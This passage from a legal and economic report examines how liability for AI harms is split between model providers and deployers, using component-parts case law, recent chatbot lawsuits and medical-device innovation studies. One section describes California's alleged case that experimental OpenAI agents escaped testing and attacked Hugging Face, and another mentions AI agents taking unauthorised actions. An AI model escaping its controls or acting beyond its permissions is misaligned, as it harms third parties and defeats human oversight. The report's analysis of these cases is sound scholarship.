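The majority's rule has a different drawback, because it left the patients with claims against a bankrupt company. Under Hay and Spier's residual liability, Du Pont would have paid the damages that Vitek could not. The Eighth Circuit refused to make a parts supplier the insurer of whatever its customers built. In economic terms, its concern about those few cents of film resembles Hay and Spier's concern about safe customers paying for dangerous ones. Unless Du Pont charged medical buyers more, it would have had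 to recover the cost of jaw injuries from the makers of frying pans and pipe insulation.

### Warning the buyer instead of the victim

Three related defences deal with claims that a supplier should have warned the people who were hurt. They overlap, and courts often combine them.

Under the bulk supplier defence, a firm that sells a material in bulk can usually satisfy its duty to warn final users by warning its buyer, because it has no package to label. The sophisticated purchaser defence applies when the buyer already understands the danger. Under the informed intermediary defence, a supplier may rely on a knowledgeable firm or person between it and the user to pass on a warning. For example, a drug company may warn the prescribing doctor instead of the patient.

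The trial judge in the jaw implant litigation accepted a combination of the first two as an alternative ground for his decision. He held that even if Du Pont owed the patients a warning, it had met that duty by making sure Vitek understood the risks. The Eighth Circuit decided the case on the component rule and did not rely on this ground.

In the clinic case, a provider could tell the software company about omissions in long records and expect it to tell the doctors. The defence would be fairly strong if the provider had published an error rate for records over a certain length. A general notice that AI can make mistakes is much weaker than Du Pont's letter, which identified the material, the kind of joint and the way it failed. None of these defences excuses a flaw in the component itself.

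### Liability for someone else's part

Asbestos lawsuits raised the reverse question of whether the maker of a sound product is liable for a dangerous part that another firm supplied. Patrick O'Neil served on the aircraft carrier USS Oriskany from 1965 to 1967 and supervised men who repaired equipment in its engine and boiler rooms. He died about forty years later of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Crane and Warren had made valves and pumps, respectively, for the ship at least twenty years before he came aboard. The Navy had since replaced the original asbestos seals in this equipment with other companies' products, and other companies had also made the insulation around it.

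In *O'Neil v. Crane Co* (2012), the California Supreme Court ruled for the manufacturers, Crane and Warren. It held that a manufacturer is not liable for harm caused by another firm's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combination of the products. Foreseeing the combination is not enough. The court reasoned that such manufacturers generally have no continuing business relationship, cannot press one another to make safer products, and earn nothing from one another's sales. It also reasoned that requiring manufacturers to warn about other firms' products would overwhelm users with warnings.

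The court distinguished an earlier case about power tools that workers used with abrasive discs. Those tools had no function without the discs, and using them inevitably produced toxic dust, so their makers could be liable for failing to warn.

Seven years later, in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court went further in a similar dispute under maritime law. Two Navy veterans had developed cancer after working near pumps, turbines and other equipment that needed asbestos to function. The manufacturers had delivered much of it without asbestos, which the Navy added later. The asbestos suppliers were bankrupt and the Navy was apparently immune from suit. By six votes to three, the justices held that a manufacturer must warn when three conditions hold:

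- Its product requires the incorporation of a part.
- It knows or has reason to know that the combined product is likely to be dangerous in its intended uses.
- It has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger.

Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, reasoned that the maker of the main product often understands the finished combination better than the maker of a part. The majority did not rule out that the parts maker also has a duty, and limited its decision to maritime cases, where courts have traditionally shown special concern for sailors.

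Justice Gorsuch replied in dissent that a product's maker can generally avoid its risks at the lowest cost, and that sharing the duty to warn weakens the maker's incentive to give a good warning. He suspected that the asbestos suppliers' bankruptcy had influenced the majority. His argument about incentives is persuasive if one good warning would be enough, but weaker where two firms control different precautions, as in the clinic example.

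These two cases matter for software that customers connect to a model of their own choosing. Suppose the software company sold its summariser without a model, and each clinic used its own account with a provider. Under *O'Neil*, the company could argue that it never sold the part that made the mistake. But the summariser is useless without a model, and the *DeVries* majority counted that as one way a product can require a part. If other courts followed *DeVries*, the company would have to warn about omissions that it had reason to know of and that doctors did not expect.

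### A generic part with many uses

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a chatbot case that Sayidali analyses, a federal court in Florida considered whether Google could be liable as the maker of a component. The first argument for treating a model like any other component is that it is general-purpose. If a provider with customers in medicine, advertising and banking had to study each of their products, it would face the burden that worried the Eighth Circuit.

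This favours the provider when the fault lies in how the deployer used the model, as with the 150-word limit, but not when the model itself is at fault. Teflon film behaved as Teflon film normally does, and several courts observed that a different design would not have been Teflon. A model that retained more allergies would still be the same kind of product, and a more useful one. The patient would also have to show that the omissions amounted to a defect, since no model is free of errors. A comparable model that made far fewer such errors at the time of sale would be good evidence of a defect.

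A provider can also lose this protection through its own marketing. Du Pont offered no medical grade of Teflon and told its customers so in writing. A provider that advertised a model for summarising patient records could hardly claim that it sold a general material and left its medical use to others. A model may also make up a larger share of a customer's costs than Teflon did. Lindy, the start-up that moved to an open-weight model, had been paying more for model access than for its staff, so its provider could not compare itself to Du Pont, which sold a few cents' worth of film.

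Courts also have not settled how generic a component must be for the defence to apply. The California Supreme Court left open whether it covers only fungible components, those a buyer can exchange for another maker's without noticing. Foundation models have many uses but are not fungible, because two models given the same record and instructions will write different summaries.

Some scholars would give foreseeability more weight than the Eighth Circuit did. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) draws on the component cases to propose several factors for AI liability, including each firm's relative expertise and participation, the stage at which safety measures are most efficient, and whether the supplier should have foreseen the specific use. Weighing these factors would fit outcomes to the facts better but make them harder for firms to predict.

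### A part the buyer cannot inspect

Buick could have examined its wheels before fitting them. A deployer can test what a model does but usually can't examine how the provider trained it, and even someone who downloads an open model can't find its weaknesses by reading its billions of numbers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, supports developer liability in its model bill partly on the grounds that developers hold the safety information while deployers have limited ability to test the model.

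A model's opacity weakens the provider's defences, because a buyer that doesn't know about a danger doesn't count as sophisticated. Vitek employed an expert who had read the studies and disputed them, but the software company may have no comparable studies to read. It would also have a better excuse than Buick for missing a rare fault, at least against a negligence claim.

But opacity hurts the patient as well. To hold the provider liable for a defect in the model, she has to show that the model, not the software company's instructions, caused the omission, and neither firm has much reason to help her. Ramakrishnan proposes borrowing the malfunction doctrine from product liability law. If a model clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safe performance, the plaintiff could take a negligence claim to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. This would help her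 most if the same omission appeared in several companies' products. If it appeared in only one, the software company's word limit would remain a plausible explanation, and a court might want her to rule it out first.

### A part the supplier keeps changing

Du Pont could do nothing about a roll of film after shipping it. When it stopped supplying Vitek in 1989, the implants already in patients' jaws stayed there. A provider that runs its model on its own computers, however, can correct a fault for every customer at once, or cut off a customer whose product is hurting people.

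Much of the reasoning in *O'Neil* applies poorly to a foundation model provider. The provider has a continuing relationship with the deployer, earns money from every summary, and can press the deployer to change its product by threatening to withdraw access. The provider also supplies the clinic's model updates, whereas Crane escaped liability because other companies had made the replacement seals that O'Neil encountered.

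Updates can also make the deployer's testing out of date. Suppose the software company checks a thousand records in March, and in April the provider replaces the model with one that writes shorter summaries. Cardozo's duty of inspection is hard to apply here, because the company tested a model that has since been replaced. If the provider gave notice and offered to keep the old version available, the company should have tested again. If the provider did neither, the victim has a good argument that the new version was defective for lack of a warning. It is less clear whether an update amounts to substantial participation in the deployer's design, since the comments on section 5 exclude ordinary technical services.

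Monitoring brings back the problem in Heaney's dissent. A provider that has logged thousands of medical records passing through its model can't plausibly deny knowing about that use. But if knowledge alone created liability, providers might stop monitoring. Courts could reduce this danger by also asking what a provider should have noticed given its access, but providers would then have to review their customers' products, the burden section 5 was written to avoid. Providers of open-weight models remain much closer to Du Pont's position.

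### A part with few substitutes

Section 5 applies the same two tests, for defects and participation, regardless of a supplier's market power. When a lack of substitutes came up in court, it rarely helped the victim. Courts treated Teflon's unusual properties as a reason why Du Pont could not have designed it differently. In *O'Neil*, the plaintiffs' expert admitted that asbestos had no acceptable substitute until the late 1960s, but the court attributed the choice of asbestos to the Navy, not the valve makers.

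Under *DeVries*, a lack of alternatives can even add to the buyer's duties, because a manufacturer must warn about a dangerous part that its product requires. Gorsuch asked what "required" means when a substitute exists but costs more or works less well. A deployer that depended on one provider's model would have a new duty to warn, while the provider's duties would stay the same.

Bargaining power is one of the reasons courts give for strict liability. California holds retailers strictly liable partly because they can press manufacturers to make safer goods and share the cost with them. A software company with thirty employees has little power to press a leading model provider, but courts have not made a retailer's liability depend on its actual influence over the manufacturer.

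A provider with market power might also benefit from the defences about warnings. Du Pont could make its customers sign that they understood the risks and accepted responsibility, and a provider whose customers cannot easily leave could put such a statement in every contract. The signature would not bind the patient, whose rights, as Cardozo held, come from the law, not the contract, but it could still be evidence that the deployer was a sophisticated buyer. Courts would have to ask whether the provider had given the deployer specific information about the danger, as Du Pont did, or had only obtained a signature on its standard terms.

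## Court cases against AI model providers and deployers

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's death, has tested whether the component parts rule can apply to a company behind a language model. It is also the best-known AI case in which a victim's family sued both the firm that sold the product and a firm further up the supply chain.

### The claims against Google

Sewell Setzer III, of Florida, began using Character.AI shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. The app lets people talk to AI characters, and he grew attached to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, said that he withdrew from his family and that his mental health declined. He died by suicide in February 2024. That October, Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

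Google had not sold the app. The families' lawyers claimed that the founders had developed the underlying technology as Google employees and left in 2021 after Google refused to release their chatbot (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Google rehired both founders and licensed some of Character.AI's technology in a $2.7 billion deal in August 2024, six months after Setzer died. The deal is therefore not evidence that Google shaped the app he used.

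The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At this stage a judge assumes that the facts the plaintiff alleges are true and decides only whether they would entitle her to a legal remedy. In May 2025 Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others continue.

She held that the app could legally be a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025), in *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?*, list the alleged design flaws: the characters imitated human mannerisms, and the app did not confirm users' ages, let them exclude indecent content, or give them a way to report problems.

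The component claim against Google rested on these allegations:

- Google invented and first built the model behind the app.
- Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design.
- Google gave Character Technologies access to computing infrastructure that the app needed.
- Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app, and the integration made the app defective.

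Google replied that the complaint identified no proprietary Google component in the app, but Conway found the allegations sufficient. Afterwards, a Google spokesperson said the two companies were "entirely separate" and that Google had not created, designed or managed the app or any component of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025). Neither Garcia nor Google ever had to prove their account.

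Conway also let proceed a claim that Google had aided Character Technologies' wrongdoing, which requires that Google knew of it. She inferred this knowledge from Google's decision in 2021 not to release the chatbot, after employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a model's words. Eric Goldman, a law professor, objects in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that either company might have dealt with the concern in the meantime, though Conway could not consider evidence of that at this stage.

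### How far the ruling reaches

Goldman feared that the ruling could make any company that supplies a model strictly liable for whatever others build on it. Providers might then sell only their own products and stop letting other firms build on their models, which would concentrate the market further. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), a lawyer also reads the ruling broadly and warns that cloud companies and hardware makers could face similar suits.

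A narrower reading seems more likely to last. Conway relied on Google's "considerable level of involvement" in the app's model. On the aiding claim, she distinguished an earlier case in which Twitter had offered its ordinary service to everyone, because Google had allegedly tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies' needs. The note summariser's maker uses the same API as thousands of other customers, so the API provider could argue that its own position is much closer to Twitter's.

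Character Technologies could also have fixed the alleged flaws itself. A firm that supplies a model through an API does not design the sign-up page where an app might check a user's age. A component claim against such a firm would usually need a flaw in the model itself, and Conway's distinction between design and expression could make that claim harder to bring. A missing allergy screen is plainly part of the summariser's design, but a summary that leaves out an allergy could count as expression. Courts that adopted the distinction might find it easier to hear product claims against the software company than against the provider. Goldman calls the distinction illusory because nobody can describe an app's defects without discussing what it tells its users.

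### A settlement and a bankruptcy

Conway refused to allow an early appeal in July 2025, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The terms were not available, so the public does not know how much of the money, if any, came from Google. Nolan found no admission of liability in the court filings. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case.

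Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. CBS News's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes its chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed high development costs, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the reason. The company owed more than $50 million, and Disney had offered $20 million. If the sale raised no more than that and all creditors ranked equally, they would receive less than 40 cents on the dollar.

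The company had attracted a $2.7 billion deal only two years earlier, which shows how quickly a deployer can become judgment-proof. A family with a new claim against it would have a strong reason to sue Google as well. That supports making providers cover what deployers can't pay, but it also supports the complaint that plaintiffs will pursue a rich supplier however small its part in the harm.

### Firms that dealt with the customer

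Outside the United States, two early decisions held the customer-facing firm responsible without deciding what its technology supplier owed. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days, although the airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a British Columbia small claims tribunal held the airline responsible.

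The tribunal rejected the argument and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, and the tribunal did not decide whether the airline could have recovered the money from a supplier.

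In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite the case in arguing that a deployer could not defend itself by claiming that its AI agent was unpredictable. Negligence law requires that a firm could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happened, and AI agents have already taken unauthorised actions in published incidents. The same reasoning would apply to a provider, which has usually seen more of its model's failures than any one customer has.

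The Guangzhou Internet Court dealt more directly with a firm that relied on someone else's model. In February 2024 it ruled against a Chinese website that sold AI image generation. Users could generate pictures resembling Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, and the company with the Chinese rights to the character sued. The website said it got its images through another firm's model.

The court still found that the website had infringed copyright and had taken too little care, because it offered no complaint channel, did not warn users against infringement and did not label its images clearly. The court ordered the website to stop generating the pictures and pay 10,000 yuan of the 300,000 that the plaintiff wanted. But it refused to order the website to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the website had not trained the model. So the deployer had to take the precautions within its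 control, and the upstream firm, which could have changed the model, was not a defendant.

*Mobley v. Workday* moves responsibility in the other direction, from the business using a tool to the vendor that supplied it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday instead of the employers he had applied to. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and been turned down each time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

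In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed Mobley's discrimination claims against Workday to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. She reasoned that the employers had allegedly handed Workday part of the decision about whom to reject, whereas someone who sorts applicants with a spreadsheet still makes the decision. In May 2025 she let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join his age discrimination claim. Workday denies discriminating, and neither ruling decided whether it had.

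The agent theory comes from employment law and may not extend to injuries like the patient's, but its logic would still matter to providers whose models carry out whole tasks. A model that reads the record and renews the prescription would be harder to describe as a tool than one that drafts a summary for a doctor, and its supplier would be less like a seller of spreadsheets.

### A provider's own tests

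California's suit against OpenAI involves no deployer. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* on 16 November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July 2026 AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. It also alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

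California alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes or leaves out safeguards when it tests models, while assuring the public that it keeps these tests under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state is suing under its unfair competition law and for public nuisance, a claim against conduct that endangers the community at large, and seeks court orders and civil penalties. In his newsletter later that week, Attorney General Bonta accused the company of putting growth and speed ahead of safety, The News International reported in *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The case has just begun, and no court has tested the allegations.

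If the allegations are true, the argument for making the provider pay is unusually simple, because no customer chose the test, wrote the agents' instructions or could have stopped the agents. Penalties would go to the state, so the suit would not compensate Hugging Face. It might still establish how much care a provider must take before a model reaches its customers, which would matter in later suits over products built on that model.

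### Why no court has divided the damages

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have divided damages between a foundation model provider and a deployer. Most of the leading cases did not involve both types of firm.

| Case | Defendants | Firm not in court | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia* | App maker, its founders and Google | None | Settled on undisclosed terms |
| *Moffatt* | Airline | Any outside supplier of the chatbot | Airline paid about C$812 |
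| Guangzhou Ultraman case | Image website | Supplier of the model | Website paid 10,000 yuan |
| *Mobley* | Software vendor | Employers | No ruling yet on whether the software discriminated |
| *People v. OpenAI Foundation* | Model provider | No deployer involved | Filed in November 2026 |

Many other lawsuits concern chatbots that the provider sells directly to the public. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) describes new wrongful death suits against OpenAI and Google. California's courts have also grouped a set of cases as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". One of the best-known suits concerns the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, and OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT was responsible. A verdict in these cases could settle whether a chatbot is a product and what counts as a defect in it, but OpenAI is both provider and deployer of ChatGPT,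 so the jury would not have to divide liability between two firms.

Other cases settle before a court rules, and a large provider has more reason to settle than a small one. Suppose a family has an even chance of winning $1 million at trial, and a loss would also cost the provider $20 million in later claims from other products. The family's expected award is $500,000, while the provider's expected loss is $10.5 million. Before legal fees, any settlement between those figures leaves both better off than a trial. The more products a provider supplies, the more an unfavourable precedent would cost it, so market concentration may keep the hardest question out of court.

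The published cases are a poor guide to how often providers and deployers each pay. They cover suicides, a plane ticket, cartoon images, job applications and a cyberattack, and none concerns an error like the missing allergy. Providers and deployers may also be settling disputes privately under their contracts. The small awards against deployers show that courts will not let a firm blame its software, but they do not show that the deployer should bear the whole loss.

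### Negligence or product liability

Until courts issue more judgments, they have to choose which body of law to develop. Ramakrishnan writes that most scholars of AI liability have been hostile to negligence and favoured other rules. He defends negligence as the main basis for claims against firms that build foundation models, if courts extend it in two ways.

Negligence can cover harms that product liability may not. Ramakrishnan lists open-source release, private access to a model and a developer's internal use among the situations that product liability fits badly. For example, OpenAI had not sold anything to Hugging Face, so Hugging Face would struggle to argue that the agents that attacked it were a defective product. In a negligence case, the court would instead consider whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care in its tests. Similarly, a California court held in 2023 that social media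 platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims against them, and in March 2026 a jury found the companies behind Instagram and YouTube negligent.

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence better accounts for benefits that go to people other than the seller. Suppose a model would be worth $100 million to society, of which the provider could collect $30 million in revenue after its other costs, and would cause $40 million of harm even with every sensible precaution. Under strict liability the provider would lose $10 million by releasing the model, so it would withhold it, although release would leave society $60 million better off. Under negligence a careful provider would release it, and the people harmed would bear the $40 million. This argument weakens as a provider gains the power to charge for more of the model's value, because it could then afford to pay for the harm. The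 other argument from market power, that liability raises an already high price, still counts against strict liability.

The first change he proposes would widen the duty of care. Courts often deny compensation in negligence cases for purely financial or emotional losses. He would allow it when a model causes such losses through conduct much like a person's serious wrong. The attack alleged in California would be a natural example, since a person who broke into the same computers would be committing a crime.

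The second is the malfunction doctrine, which would let a jury infer carelessness from what the model did. It would cover clear failures of expected safety and conduct resembling a crime or an intentional wrong. Claims over the latter would probably reach providers more often than deployers. If the summariser threatened a patient, nobody would suppose that the software company had asked for threats, so the model would be the suspected cause.

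Product liability is still considerably better for the patient, because she doesn't have to find out what either firm did during development. Under negligence, even with the malfunction doctrine, a provider could win by showing the jury that it tested thoroughly.

Product liability and negligence are similar when the alleged defect is in the design. Many American courts then ask whether a reasonable safer design was available, which is much the same as asking whether the maker took due care. The choice between the two matters most when a model was as safe as anyone could then make it and still failed. In such cases, people who care mainly about compensation have reason to prefer product liability, while people who worry that liability will keep useful models off the market have reason to prefer negligence.

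Under either approach, lawsuits can still discourage companies from looking for risks, because what they find can be used against them. Conway inferred Google's knowledge partly from its employees' warnings, and California's complaint relies on OpenAI's admission about its lost agents. In a negligence case, a court can treat a failure to look for risks as careless, and California does accuse OpenAI of missing signs that its agents had escaped. But a court can do this only after outsiders learn about the risk, which is why Ramakrishnan would have public bodies or independent experts check developers' safety work before anyone is hurt.

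## Statistical studies of liability in other industries

AI lawsuits are too few and too recent to show how liability changes what firms build or how careful they are, but some older industries have decades of records. The US Congress has several times lifted liability from a manufacturer or supplier, and in some cases economists have compared what firms and their customers did before and after. Four of these laws are relevant to whether providers or deployers should be liable.

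| Industry | Law | Who is shielded | Who pays for injuries instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical implants | Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998 | Suppliers of materials and components | The implant's maker, if it has the money |
| Small aircraft | General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 | Makers of aircraft and parts more than 18 years old | Mostly owners and pilots, from their own pockets or insurance |
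| Nuclear power | Price-Anderson Act of 1957 | Reactor suppliers, and operators above a cap | The operator's insurance, then a levy on all large reactors |
| Childhood vaccines | National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 | Vaccine manufacturers | A no-fault compensation programme |

### Why suppliers stopped selling to implant makers

Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, used the litigation over Vitek's failed jaw implants to measure what happens when lawsuits reach an upstream firm. Du Pont had sold the Teflon film in the implants and earned a few thousand dollars from them in total. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Galasso and Luo's 2019 draft of the article counts 651 suits in more than 40 states.

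Silicone breast implants caused similar trouble at the same time. Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1995. Patients sued its parent companies, Dow Chemical and Corning, and other silicone suppliers such as General Electric.

For about thirty years, large chemical companies had sold materials to any device maker, with a warning that the buyer had to judge whether the materials were medically safe. Du Pont now refused to sell to makers of permanent implants (those that stay in the body for more than 30 days), but kept its old policy for other medical devices. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others demanded strong indemnities and proof of insurance before selling. Suppliers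 had little to lose by leaving the implant market, which was worth about 0.005 percent of what polymers earned in other industries.

The withdrawal affected much more than jaw and breast implants, because the same companies supplied materials for pacemakers, heart valves and sutures. Device makers told a Senate subcommittee in 1994 that many materials had no other supplier. Some device makers were stockpiling what they could still buy, which left less money for new products.

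Galasso and Luo explain the decision with a model of a supplier that has market power. Suppose the values that implant makers place on a unit of material are spread evenly from $0 to $100, and the material costs almost nothing to produce. The supplier charges $50, and half of the implant makers buy. If each sale adds $40 in expected legal costs, the supplier charges $70 and three in ten buy. If the legal costs exceed $100 per sale, no implant maker would pay enough to cover them, so the supplier stops selling.

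In practice, suppliers rarely charged implant makers a separate price, partly because buyers could get the same material through wholesalers. A supplier that charges everyone the same price has to raise it for makers of carpets and car parts too, and loses some of their business. If its other markets are nine times the size of the implant market, the model's equations imply that it should stop selling to implant makers once expected legal costs pass about $51.

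### Counting the missing implants

The study measured innovation by patents, which the US patent office sorts into narrow subclasses such as artificial vocal cords or finger bandages. Galasso and Luo searched the patents' text for implant terms and classed a subclass as implant if at least 80 percent of its patents concerned implants. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failures of those products could themselves have discouraged inventors. They then compared implant subclasses with other medical device subclasses from 1985 to 1995, using 46,645 patents in almost 2,700 subclasses.

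Before 1990, implant subclasses received an average of 0.52 fewer patents a year than other subclasses. After 1990 the other subclasses averaged 2.06, so implant subclasses would have averaged 1.54 if the gap had stayed the same. They averaged 0.56 fewer than that, or 36 percent less. Patenting in the two groups had moved in parallel before Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and the gap grew through 1995 as more suppliers left.

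Inventors switching from implants to other devices could exaggerate the estimated fall in implant patenting. When Galasso and Luo excluded everyone who patented in both groups, the fall was still 0.46 patents a year, so switching explains at most 17 percent of the original estimate. They found similar results when they compared implants with drugs instead of other devices.

The loss of suppliers is the most convincing explanation for the decline in implant patents, though probably not the only one. Patients may also have lost faith in implants, or implant makers may have feared lawsuits against themselves. Foreign companies faced the same patients and the same liability law when they sold in the United States, but they could more easily buy materials from suppliers elsewhere. Implant patents by American firms fell relative to those of foreign firms, which suggests that the shortage of materials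 mattered. Hospital records also show no significant drop in implant operations.

The fall affected firms of every size but was smallest among the six largest, which could probably indemnify suppliers or find materials abroad more easily. It was also large among the patents that later inventors cited most, so the lost inventions were not all trivial.

Galasso and Luo found no significant decline in patents in the chemical subclasses covering the affected materials, even for Du Pont. Demand for new polymers came almost entirely from other industries, so suppliers kept inventing as before. Lawsuits against the suppliers therefore reduced their customers' innovation rather than their own.

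Patents are an imperfect measure because some inventions are never patented, some patented devices never reach patients, and patent counts do not show whether the missing implants would have been safe. As a check, the study also used applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for high-risk devices. One version of this comparison shows a fall of about 50 percent, though these estimates are less precise than the patent estimates and vary with the method. Galasso and Luo estimate the value of the lost devices at $4.1 billion or more a year, but this figure does not fully count the benefit of fewer product failures. The study also does not measure how the withdrawal affected compensation for injured patients.

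### What the 1998 Act changed

The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act lets a supplier of materials or components ask a court to dismiss it early from a lawsuit over an implant. The supplier must have taken no part in designing, testing or producing the implant, and its material must not be defective. These conditions resemble the component parts rule that had already protected Du Pont, so the main change was to let suppliers leave a case before paying for years of litigation. In the Act's first 18 years, suppliers invoked it five times and won each time.

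Over the next four or five years, implant patents by American firms returned to their pre-1990 level relative to other device patents. They did not then rise above it, which suggests that the inventions missing from the 1990s were lost, not delayed. The evidence that the Act caused the recovery is weaker than the evidence for the fall. If nothing had really changed, there would be a 9 percent chance of seeing so large a difference between the two periods. Implant makers had also spent those years finding other materials and offering suppliers better indemnities.

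Nothing replaced the suppliers' liability, so if another implant maker went bankrupt, its patients would be in the position of Vitek's.

### Would model providers withdraw?

Galasso and Luo mention AI as a natural setting for the same problem. They expect liability to drive suppliers away where a few large firms sell a general input to many industries, many buyers are small enough to go bankrupt, and harm is hard to predict or write contracts about. Foundation models fit this description fairly well.

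The main difference is that Du Pont could stop selling to implant makers with almost no effect on its revenue, while deployers are a main source of revenue for the leading model providers. Based on the economic model, this seems to make withdrawal less likely but does not rule it out. If a supplier charged all its customers the same price and the risky market made up four fifths of its business, it would leave that market only once expected legal costs reached about $69 a unit, instead of $51.

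Most providers could drop some deployers and keep serving the rest, though. For example, a provider could forbid medical uses in its terms or refuse uninsured medical customers. Makers of clinical note summarisers may account for a tiny share of its revenue, as implant makers did for Du Pont. In the earlier clinic example, $30 of expected harm per clinic remained each year even when both firms took care. A provider that earned $25 a year from each clinic and had to pay for all that harm would need to charge at least $5 more or drop clinics as customers.

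Model providers have options that polymer suppliers lacked. They can charge medical customers more, because API access is harder to resell than polymer film, and they can correct a model already in use. If providers stopped serving medical customers, deployers might also be hurt less than implant makers were, since open-weight models are a partial substitute, much as foreign polymers were for foreign device makers.

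The episode supports letting providers out of lawsuits quickly when their models were not at fault. Du Pont's material worked as it normally did, and the company's costs came from defending cases it won. The episode is often treated as a warning against upstream liability in general, but it is much weaker evidence for shielding a provider whose model omits allergies in every product built on it. The 1998 Act would not have protected a supplier of defective material either.

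### Lawsuits against the firms that made the product

A provider that is liable for its own defective model is more like an implant maker than like Du Pont. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) studies this kind of case using data on 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. It matches FDA applications for new devices with 37 large groups of federal lawsuits, which contained 215,483 individual cases against 16 of the companies.

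In product categories that drew lawsuits at some point, a company had about a 37 percent chance of applying to sell a new device in a year without litigation. During litigation, this chance fell by about 40 percent, to roughly 22 percent. Other companies selling the same kind of device also became less likely to apply, but the drop was about half as large. The typical case lasted seven years, and applications recovered starting around the second year after it ended.

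Defendants kept introducing devices in other categories, even closely related ones, and their patenting did not slow. Galasso and Luo think some firms hold back improved designs during a lawsuit because a plaintiff could present the change as evidence that the old design was defective. A model provider sued over omitted allergies might similarly hesitate to release a model that omits fewer. Courts and legislatures could reduce this problem by keeping later improvements out of evidence.

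Litigation may have coincided with falling sales or bad publicity, which could also delay new products, so Galasso and Luo looked for changes in lawsuits that had little to do with the companies' plans. The first came from an FDA policy. Between 1999 and 2019, the agency let manufacturers of certain devices report injuries and malfunctions in bulk to an unpublished database, which received 5.8 million reports. Lawsuits became more likely as public reports accumulated, but unpublished reports made no difference, presumably because lawyers could not search them. The second was a 2008 Supreme Court decision, *Riegel v. Medtronic*, which protected devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review from many state-law claims. Both comparisons confirmed the slowdown and suggested that it was, if anything, larger than the simple estimate.

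The hidden database suggests that the number of lawsuits depends on what outsiders can find out as well as on the harm itself. If AI providers and deployers do not have to report failures publicly, victims may seldom sue, whatever the liability rule.

Devices introduced during and after litigation seem to have been safer. They drew fewer reports of problems, and a smaller share of those reports involved deaths or injuries. During litigation, defendants also filed more patents that mentioned safety or product failures, but this effect disappeared when the cases ended. The evidence from the reports is suggestive at best, because the data do not show how often doctors used each device. A new device may have fewer reported injuries because fewer patients received it, or because doctors avoided using it on the sickest patients.

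Viscusi and Moore (1993), whose work Galasso and Luo summarise, similarly found that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs in the 1980s spent more on research relative to their size. The study compared different firms at one time, so it cannot show that liability caused the research spending. Companies in hazardous, inventive businesses such as drugs may spend heavily on both insurance and research.

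In a 2017 study, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. Doctors who expect to pay for mistakes probably have more reason to buy safer equipment. If so, holding users liable can encourage manufacturers to make safer products, at least where users can tell which products are safer.

Together, these studies weaken the claim that product liability generally stops innovation. Lawsuits against a product's maker delayed new versions of that product for several years and may have improved them. Lawsuits caused widespread and lasting damage when they reached suppliers that earned almost nothing from the product.

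### Small aircraft after 1994

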